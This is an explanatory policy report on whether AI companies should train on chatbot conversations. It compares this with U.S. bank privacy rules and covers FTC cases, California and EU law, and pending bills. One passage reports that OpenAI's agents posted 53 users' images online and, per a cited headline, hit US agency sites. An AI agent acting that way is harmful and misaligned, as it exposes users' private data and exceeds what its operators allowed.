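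Filters like this work best on the parts of a conversation that look like a bank record. If Dana types her brother's name and account number, the software can mask both. If she writes that he is the only vet on a small island and has gambled away the clinic's money, the software may find nothing to mask, yet anyone on the island would know who she means.

After training, a company can try unlearning, which means training the model further so that it stops producing certain information. It can also limit memorization during training with differential privacy, which restricts how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise to hide its remaining influence.

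*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compared four remedies. Methods applied after training, including one designed for unlearning, generally balanced privacy and the model's usefulness more consistently. Differential privacy reduced leaks more in some cases, but its results were unstable and it could make the model worse. Even the effective remedies left "ample room for improvement".

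Timing matters more for a training opt-out than for a bank opt-out because a company can't reliably undo training on a user's conversations. A bank customer who opts out late can still prevent the next sale of her data, and an old mailing list becomes less useful as people move. A waiting period like the 30 days in the bank rule would give new chatbot users time to refuse before the company trained on their conversations.

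### The number of conversations

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by economists at OpenAI and several universities, reports that 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, according to a passage quoted in National Review. That is about 26 messages per person. By September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its services in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, but gave no new message count. At the 2025 rate, they would send about 31 billion messages a week.

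A larger share of these messages now concerns private life. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% of the total. The study covers only consumer accounts, which OpenAI trains on by default.

If the disclosure rates in the two studies of donated histories held for all users, 4 to 6 billion of the 18 billion weekly messages would have contained personal information. The studies' participants weren't typical, so the real number could be well outside that range, but it would still be very large.

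The chatbot market is also far more concentrated than banking. Thousands of US banks each hold part of the public's financial records, whereas ChatGPT has more than half of the US chatbot market, according to estimates cited by King and colleagues. This makes regulation easier in one respect, because a clearer privacy setting at one company would reach most users. But one mistake or break-in could expose the conversations of hundreds of millions of people.

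### Is training the milder use?

When a bank gives a customer's record to an outside company, the record identifies her. U.S. Bank's telemarketing partner could call particular people because it knew who they were and what accounts they had. A criminal who obtains such a record can use it to impersonate the customer or make a convincing scam call.

Training doesn't single anyone out in this way. Based on the 2025 figures, an average user's messages made up one part in 700 million of everything people typed into ChatGPT. The company wants general patterns, such as how people phrase questions about tax, and doesn't need to know that Dana asked one. She also uses the product that the training improves, while a bank customer whose name goes to a furniture retailer may get only advertising.

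This is a good argument about the training step, at least for ordinary conversations that a model sees once. But the part about benefits is weaker. If Dana's messages are too small a share of the data to harm her, they are also too small to improve the chatbot noticeably. She benefits from other people's conversations, and would still benefit if she opted out. The benefit is a reason for a company to want many people to take part, but it doesn't show that any one of them gains by doing so.

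The main reply is that a company can't train on conversations without first storing them. In storage, Dana's conversation isn't a faint trace in a model but a complete transcript, which someone can read, copy or steal. Mireshghallah and Li list several cases in which outsiders could see people's chats:

- In January 2025, security researchers found an open database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, with more than a million lines of logs that included chat history.
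- The following month, a breach at OmniGPT, a service that gives access to several chatbots, exposed more than 34 million messages.
- In July 2025, news reports described a flaw in Meta AI that had let users see other people's prompts and the replies.

Courts can also prevent deletion. In May 2025, a federal court hearing The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve consumer conversations, including those that users had deleted.

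A service's design can expose conversations even when no one breaks in. In the summer of 2025, thousands of ChatGPT conversations that people had shared through a link appeared in Google search results (OECD, *OpenAI Removes ChatGPT Sharing Feature After Private Conversations Indexed by Google*, 2025).

Most of these cases show the risks of storing conversations rather than of training on them. A chatbot that never trained on conversations would still need to store them to show users their history, and opting out of training would not have stopped Google from listing a shared link. Someone who mainly fears a leak would get more protection from deleting old conversations than from turning off training.

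Training still adds to the risk. It gives a company a reason to keep conversations longer, as Anthropic does when the training setting is on, and to have contractors read them. It also puts copies into systems where engineers build and test new models, and those systems can fail in ways that a chat archive wouldn't. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its agents had posted online 53 images from ChatGPT users who had not opted out of training (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode*).

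Those users' images would not have leaked if they had opted out before uploading them. *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said it can't link the images back to accounts. Removing account details makes it harder for a stranger to identify the users, but it presumably also keeps OpenAI from telling them what happened. A bank that leaks a customer's record normally knows whose it was.

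## What law stands behind the notice and the choice?

A customer can't sue a bank under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act for failing to send her a privacy notice or for selling her name after she has opted out. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act* explains that the law has no private right of action, so only government agencies can enforce it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has the main role, the banking agencies can act against banks, and states enforce the law against insurance companies. A 2019 Congressional Research Service table lists the Securities and Exchange Commission as the enforcer for brokers and investment advisers. The Federal Trade Commission covers companies that no other federal regulator does, such as car dealers.

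Bank regulators work mostly through confidential examinations, so banks may face consequences even though few cases are public. But GAO found that examiners didn't routinely test whether banks honored opt-outs, and a customer who suspects that her bank didn't honor hers can do little except complain.

### Two cases under the Privacy Rule

The FTC has brought only a few public cases under the Privacy Rule. One concerned TaxSlayer, an online tax preparation service that more than 950,000 people used to file returns in 2016. Late in 2015, hackers tried passwords stolen from other websites and got into nearly 9,000 accounts, according to the FTC (2017). They filed fraudulent returns in some customers' names and collected the refunds.

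The FTC's *TaxSlayer, LLC; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2017) describes two violations of the Privacy Rule in a complaint that was mostly about security. TaxSlayer had put its privacy policy near the end of a long license agreement, without telling customers why the policy mattered. It also hadn't delivered the notice in a way that made customers likely to receive it, such as requiring them to acknowledge it before using the service.

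The other case concerned Venmo, PayPal's app for sending money to friends, which published payments on a social feed by default. The FTC's *PayPal, Inc.; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2018) explains that a user who set the default audience to "Participants Only" could reasonably believe that her future payments were private. To ensure that they were, she also had to change a second setting with a similar label. The FTC treated PayPal's failure to explain this as deceptive.

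The FTC also alleged that Venmo's GLBA notice was inaccurate, hard to notice and badly delivered. The notice appeared in gray text on a light gray background, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *FTC Announces Settlement for Venmo’s Alleged Violations*.

Both companies agreed to 20-year orders and to independent security assessments every two years for ten years. PayPal didn't have to pay anything, according to The Express Tribune's *PayPal settles US charges over alleged Venmo disclosure failure*. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the GLBA rules, though it can seek penalties if the company later breaks the order.

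In both cases, the FTC accused the company of notice violations and of more serious failures, such as weak security. The FTC probably would not have pursued either company over its notice alone. Neither complaint included a claim that the company had ignored an opt-out.

### What the FTC can do about AI training

No federal statute requires an AI company to publish a training notice or offer a training opt-out. The FTC's main tool is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in almost every industry. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

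If OpenAI trained on Dana's conversations after promising not to, that would be a straightforward case of deception. The ban on deception is less useful against a company that makes few promises. Ordinary training would also be hard to prove unfair, because few users could point to an injury. A working opt-out makes unfairness even harder to prove, since the company can argue that users could have avoided the training.

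The Venmo case suggests how the FTC might deal with a misleading switch. Venmo users could choose a private setting and still have payments appear in public. Similarly, if a ChatGPT user turns training off but later rates a reply, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. OpenAI discloses this exception on a help page, which gives it a defense. The FTC would have to argue that the page isn't prominent enough to correct the impression the switch gives.

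"AI (and other) Companies: Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive", a February 2024 warning from FTC staff, addresses companies that adopt looser data practices, such as AI training, and tell users only through a quiet, retroactive change to their terms. The principle goes back to a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, the seller of Hooked on Phonics, which changed its privacy policy to allow data sharing and applied the change to data it had collected under a promise not to share it.

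The FTC's warning was a blog post rather than a binding rule, and it leaves companies free to change their terms openly. Anthropic's 2025 switch to training by default would therefore be hard for the FTC to challenge. Anthropic told users about the change, made them choose, and applied it only to new chats and old ones that users resumed. The FTC could still object to the design of the pop-up, but it could not claim that Anthropic hid the change.

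The Alexa case of 2023 shows what the government can do with a more specific law. The FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely by default and of failing to delete all the data when parents asked. Amazon had kept recordings partly to improve Alexa's speech recognition. It disputed the claims but agreed to pay $25 million, delete certain data, and stop using recordings to improve its products if people had asked it to delete them.

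The penalty was available because the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers data from children under 13 and limits how long companies may keep it. No equivalent federal law covers adults' conversations with a chatbot.

In explaining its 2025 update to the COPPA rule, the FTC said that a company needs separate parental consent before it discloses a child's data to another company for AI training. This is the closest thing to a federal consent rule for training, but like the GLBA opt-out it covers disclosure, so it doesn't require separate consent for a company's own training.

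In September 2025 the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions, including some about how the companies use personal information from conversations. The FTC uses this kind of inquiry to gather information, not to accuse anyone of breaking the law.

King and colleagues report that the FTC had required three companies to delete both personal data and the algorithms they had trained on it. None was a large language model developer, and as of 2025 the agency had taken no action against one for violating privacy. A company can't pick one person's data out of a trained model, and deleting the whole algorithm avoids that problem. But regulators may be reluctant to ask for this when the model is a company's main product, because the penalty would be enormous.

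### Why California's opt-out may miss training

Twenty-two states have consumer privacy laws, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). King and colleagues consider California's law the strongest. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), residents can ask what information a company has collected about them, correct it, delete it, and limit some uses of sensitive data. They can also stop a company from selling or sharing their personal information, and the company may not treat them worse for using these rights.

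Xian and colleagues explain that "sharing" under the CCPA means only disclosing data to third parties for advertising based on people's activity across different companies' services. It excludes disclosures to service providers and contractors. A sale also requires the data to go to someone else. If Dana lives in California and tells OpenAI not to sell or share her information, OpenAI can comply fully and still train its own models on her conversations.

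The CCPA's opt-out might apply when a different company passes the conversations on. Payment for a sale under that law doesn't have to be money, so a developer who gives users' messages to OpenAI in exchange for free tokens may be selling them.

Californians have other rights that come closer to in-house training, but each has a gap:

- **Limiting sensitive data.** Dana can restrict some uses of her health information, but the right doesn't cover data that a company collects without the purpose of inferring characteristics about her. An AI company could argue that it trains on her messages to improve its answers and not to learn about her.
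- **Deletion.** She can ask a company to delete her stored conversations, with some exceptions. A 2024 amendment confirms that personal information can also exist inside an AI system, but it doesn't tell companies how to remove it from one.
- **Purpose.** The CCPA requires a company's use of data to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it collected the data, or to another compatible purpose. Regulators could try to apply this to training, but the outcome would be uncertain if the company had disclosed training from the start.

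California also has a law on training data transparency that took effect in 2026. It requires only high-level summaries from developers, and King and colleagues expect it to have limited impact. Dana wouldn't learn from the summaries whether a company had used her conversations.

### How the European Union treats training

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for any use of personal data, including training its own models, even if it never shares the data. One basis is consent. Another is legitimate interest, which requires that the company have a lawful interest, that the use be necessary for it, and that people's own interests not outweigh it.

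If a company relies on legitimate interest, people have a right to object for reasons related to their own situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Training can therefore go ahead until someone refuses, as in the United States. Unlike in the United States, the company has to justify the training even if nobody objects, and a regulator or court can reject its reasons.

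In 2024, Meta planned to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It paused the plan at the request of the Irish data protection authority, then announced in 2025 that it would go ahead with revised notices and an objection form. A German consumer organization, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta.

On May 23, 2025, the court refused. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing AI and no equally effective way to do so that was less intrusive for users. It gave weight to the fact that Meta would use only public content from adults, and that people could object or make their posts private. Meta had also taken steps to keep direct identifiers such as names and email addresses out of the data.

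This was a fast preliminary ruling made without a full trial, and it doesn't settle whether a company can train on private conversations by default. Someone describing symptoms to a chatbot doesn't expect strangers to read them, as they would with a public Facebook post. The GDPR also gives special protection to data about health, religion and sexual orientation, which a company can usually use only with explicit consent or under one of a short list of exceptions. The exception for data that people have clearly made public themselves would be little help with a private chat.

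In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal states that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, unless people's interests outweigh theirs or another law requires consent. It would also make some allowance for sensitive data that remains in training data despite efforts to keep it out. In return, people would get an unconditional right to object, without having to give a reason.

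The Commission can only propose such changes, and the European Parliament and member states' governments have to agree on a text before it becomes law. The new right to object would help only people who know about the training, and companies would find it easier to defend training by default.

### Proposals to revise the bank law

Congress is considering a bill to change the GLBA. The *GUARD Financial Data Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which House Republicans introduced on April 21, would replace "Disclosure" with "Treatment" in the heading of the law's privacy provisions. It would require banks to limit the data they collect or disclose to what is reasonably necessary for each purpose, and to delete a former customer's data on request, except for records they need to keep.

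The bill would require a bank's notice to describe, by category, how the bank uses artificial intelligence to collect, process and use customers' information. A bank that trained fraud-detection software on Dana's card payments would probably have to mention it. But the bill would give her no right to refuse that use of her information.

The bill would require banks to get consent before collecting sensitive information or disclosing it to outside companies, with some exceptions. Sensitive information includes health diagnoses, religion and precise location, but not ordinary account balances or purchases. The bill would also leave open the largest gap in the customer's opt-out, because its new limits on data don't prevent sharing under the provision that covers service providers and joint marketing.

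The bill would also override state privacy laws for financial institutions, including those in California and Vermont that require consent for some sharing. Supporters want a uniform national standard, which would simplify compliance for banks that operate in many states. Customers in the stricter states would lose protection that the GLBA now lets their legislatures provide.

In *Opposition to the Discussion Draft Amending the Gramm-Leach-Bliley-Act* (2026), a letter from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, 45 organizations opposed an earlier draft of the amendments. The letter pointed out that, because of mergers, enormous amounts of data now flow within single financial companies, which is a problem for a law that lets customers opt out only of sharing with outsiders. EPIC urged Congress not to extend notice-and-choice rules like the GLBA's at all.

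The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Data Privacy in the 119th Congress* (2026) explains that House leaders paired the bill with the SECURE Data Act, which would cover the rest of the economy. The Act would let people opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and profiling for decisions with legal effects, but the list doesn't include training a chatbot. It would also require consent for processing sensitive data, which could cover a conversation about an illness, but it leaves enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general.

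It would also let companies collect whatever is reasonably necessary for the purposes they disclose. Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC told the House hearing that this would let businesses carry on as before if they listed their practices in a policy that few people read. An AI company could list "improving our models" as a purpose and argue that it needs as many conversations as possible.

### Where the bills stand

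The current Congress had produced 49 privacy proposals by September 2026, according to an International Association of Privacy Professionals count reported in Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026). Two had become law, and neither deals with training on conversations. One requires websites to remove intimate images published without consent, and the other restricts credit bureaus from selling mortgage applicants' details.

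| Bill | What it would change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI CONSENT Act (2024) | Platforms would need express informed consent to train on personal data | Lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025 |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act (2025) | People could sue over use of their data without express prior consent | Introduced in the Senate; not enacted |
| People-First Chatbot Act (2026) | Consent for training on adults' chats; a ban for minors' chats | Introduced in the House; hadn't passed it by late August 2026 |
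| SECURE Data Act (2026) | General opt-outs, consent for sensitive data, no state rules on the same matters | House hearing in June 2026; not enacted |
| GUARD Financial Data Act (2026) | AI practices in bank notices, consent for sensitive data, no stricter state rules | Referred to a House committee; not enacted |

Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will also lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

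States have moved faster on chatbots. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 16 enacted state laws. Most require a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human, and many add protections for minors. Some bills in the tracker restrict the data companies can use for training.

### Consent before training

The AI CONSENT Act would have reversed the default for training. The FTC would have treated training without consent as an unfair or deceptive practice, according to *Luján, Welch Introduce Bill to Require Online Platforms Receive Consumers’ Consent*, from the office of Senator Ben Ray Luján. The bill would also have required the agency to study whether removing identifiers from data still protects people, given what AI can now infer.

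Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes a newer proposal, the People-First Chatbot Act, which would require affirmative consent before a company trains on an adult's chats. The Senate's AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would go further on enforcement by letting people sue. According to the National Law Review, they could join a class action even if they had signed an agreement not to. The GLBA gives bank customers no such right, and many AI services' terms limit class actions.

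The case for consent rests partly on evidence that many people stay with a default they never noticed. The case is stronger for training than for most other uses of data, because a company can't reliably undo training.

Consent also has drawbacks. Axios' *Senators unveil AI data consent bill* (2024) reports that the FTC would have had to take "consumer fatigue" into account when enforcing the AI CONSENT Act. At the hearing on the SECURE Data Act, Representative Cliff Bentz said he often scrolls quickly through policies and clicks "yes", Roll Call reported. If most users did the same, a company could collect formal consent from people who understood no more than they do now. It could also keep asking until they gave in, as banks did with overdraft coverage.

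AI companies would also lose data. At the 2025 rate, if only 5% of people agreed and they used ChatGPT as much as everyone else, OpenAI would still have had about 900 million messages a week to train on. But those who agreed might differ from other users in language, age or the questions they ask. Anthropic trained Claude under an opt-in rule until September 2025, so a developer can evidently build a leading model that way. Its decision to change the rule suggests it expected the extra data to be valuable.

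### One signal for every service

Someone who uses four chatbots has to find four settings to opt out of training. California requires companies to honor browser signals, such as Global Privacy Control, that refuse the sale or sharing of personal data. A California law passed in 2025 will require browsers to include a setting that sends such a signal from January 2027. Lawmakers could extend the signal to cover AI training.

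This would reduce the effort of refusing, as the Do Not Call Registry did for sales calls. But Xian and colleagues cite research showing that websites often ignore the existing signal despite their legal duty to honor it. Researchers can detect some of these violations by watching what a website sends to advertisers, but AI training happens on the company's own computers, so outsiders would have no comparable way to check.

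Many people also use chatbots through phone apps, which a browser setting doesn't affect. To cover the apps, a company would have to store the refusal in the user's account and apply it on every device. Someone who sends the signal from a shared family computer could then change the setting for everyone who uses the same account. A single signal also applies to every company, though a person might be willing to help one company's research but not another's.

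### A standard training label

A standard label would require every AI provider to answer the same yes-or-no questions about training, human review, storage and exceptions to the opt-out. In the mall test of bank notices, a table helped people compare companies. Journalists and researchers could use a training label even if few users read it.

A label would cost companies little but would take time to design. The bank form took regulators about three years, whereas an AI company can add a new feature or data use within weeks. Regulators have also kept the bank form's narrow scope while banks moved much of their marketing online. A safe harbor like the one for banks could make the problem worse by giving AI companies little reason to disclose anything beyond the required rows.

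Some information may work better inside the chat. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis recommends a standard notice there that people may review conversations. He also recommends that companies alert a user, where feasible, when they send one of that user's conversations for review. Finally, he proposes that rating a reply should never override an opt-out, which would shorten the label by removing one of the exceptions it has to explain.

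### A sealed mode for sensitive conversations

Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, studied the policies and interfaces of five chatbots. His main proposal is a "Sealed Mode" for topics such as physical and mental health. The company wouldn't use these conversations for advertising, or for training except under narrow safety exceptions defined in advance. It would delete them quickly by default and keep any remembered details separate from the rest of the chatbot. Staff could read a conversation only in exceptional cases, and the company would have to log their access and submit to independent reviews.

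Sealed Mode would go further than Temporary Chat by limiting what the company's staff and systems can do with the conversation, and it could keep a patient's earlier questions if she wanted. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey that Christakis cites, 45% of US adults thought chatbot companies should never store health information, so even a mode that stores it briefly would not give many people what they want.

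Parts of the technology exist. Apple's Private Cloud Compute processes AI requests on servers designed so that Apple can't see or keep the data, and Meta has described a similar system for WhatsApp. If outsiders can check these designs, users don't have to trust the company as much as they do with a switch in a settings menu. Christakis suggests several forms of oversight, from companies' own public commitments to formal certification by regulators. A company's own commitment would be the cheapest, but users would again have to rely on a promise.

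The mode would also make some safety work harder. If staff can't routinely read conversations about mental health, they may take longer to notice that a chatbot is giving dangerous advice. The company would lose training data on subjects where better answers matter a lot. Users would still have to recognize that a conversation is sensitive. Dana might ask for help with a family budget outside the sealed mode and be describing her brother's gambling ten minutes later.

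### Limits that consent can't waive

The People-First Chatbot Act also includes rules that apply regardless of what a user agrees to. Companies couldn't sell chat logs, use them for targeted advertising or profiling, or keep them for more than five years unless they had to keep them longer to comply with the act. They couldn't train on minors' chats at all.

Rules like these protect people who never read a notice or find a setting. They can also help people mentioned in someone else's conversation, such as Dana's brother, because his protection wouldn't depend on her choice. A five-year limit would fit Anthropic's current maximum for training data but would force companies that keep some conversations indefinitely to change.

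Bans also stop people from agreeing to uses they want. A teenager who speaks a rare language might like to help a chatbot learn it, and a researcher might want a company to keep a useful exchange for ten years. Lawmakers also have to decide in advance which uses are harmful enough to ban, and companies may find new uses that the law doesn't mention. General limits, such as a duty to collect only what is necessary, avoid that problem but give companies more room to argue about what they need.

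The ban on training with minors' chats would be difficult to apply because companies often don't know how old a user is. They could ask everyone for proof of age, but that would mean collecting more personal data from adults as well. Or they could leave out any conversation that might come from a minor, which would exclude some adults' conversations too.
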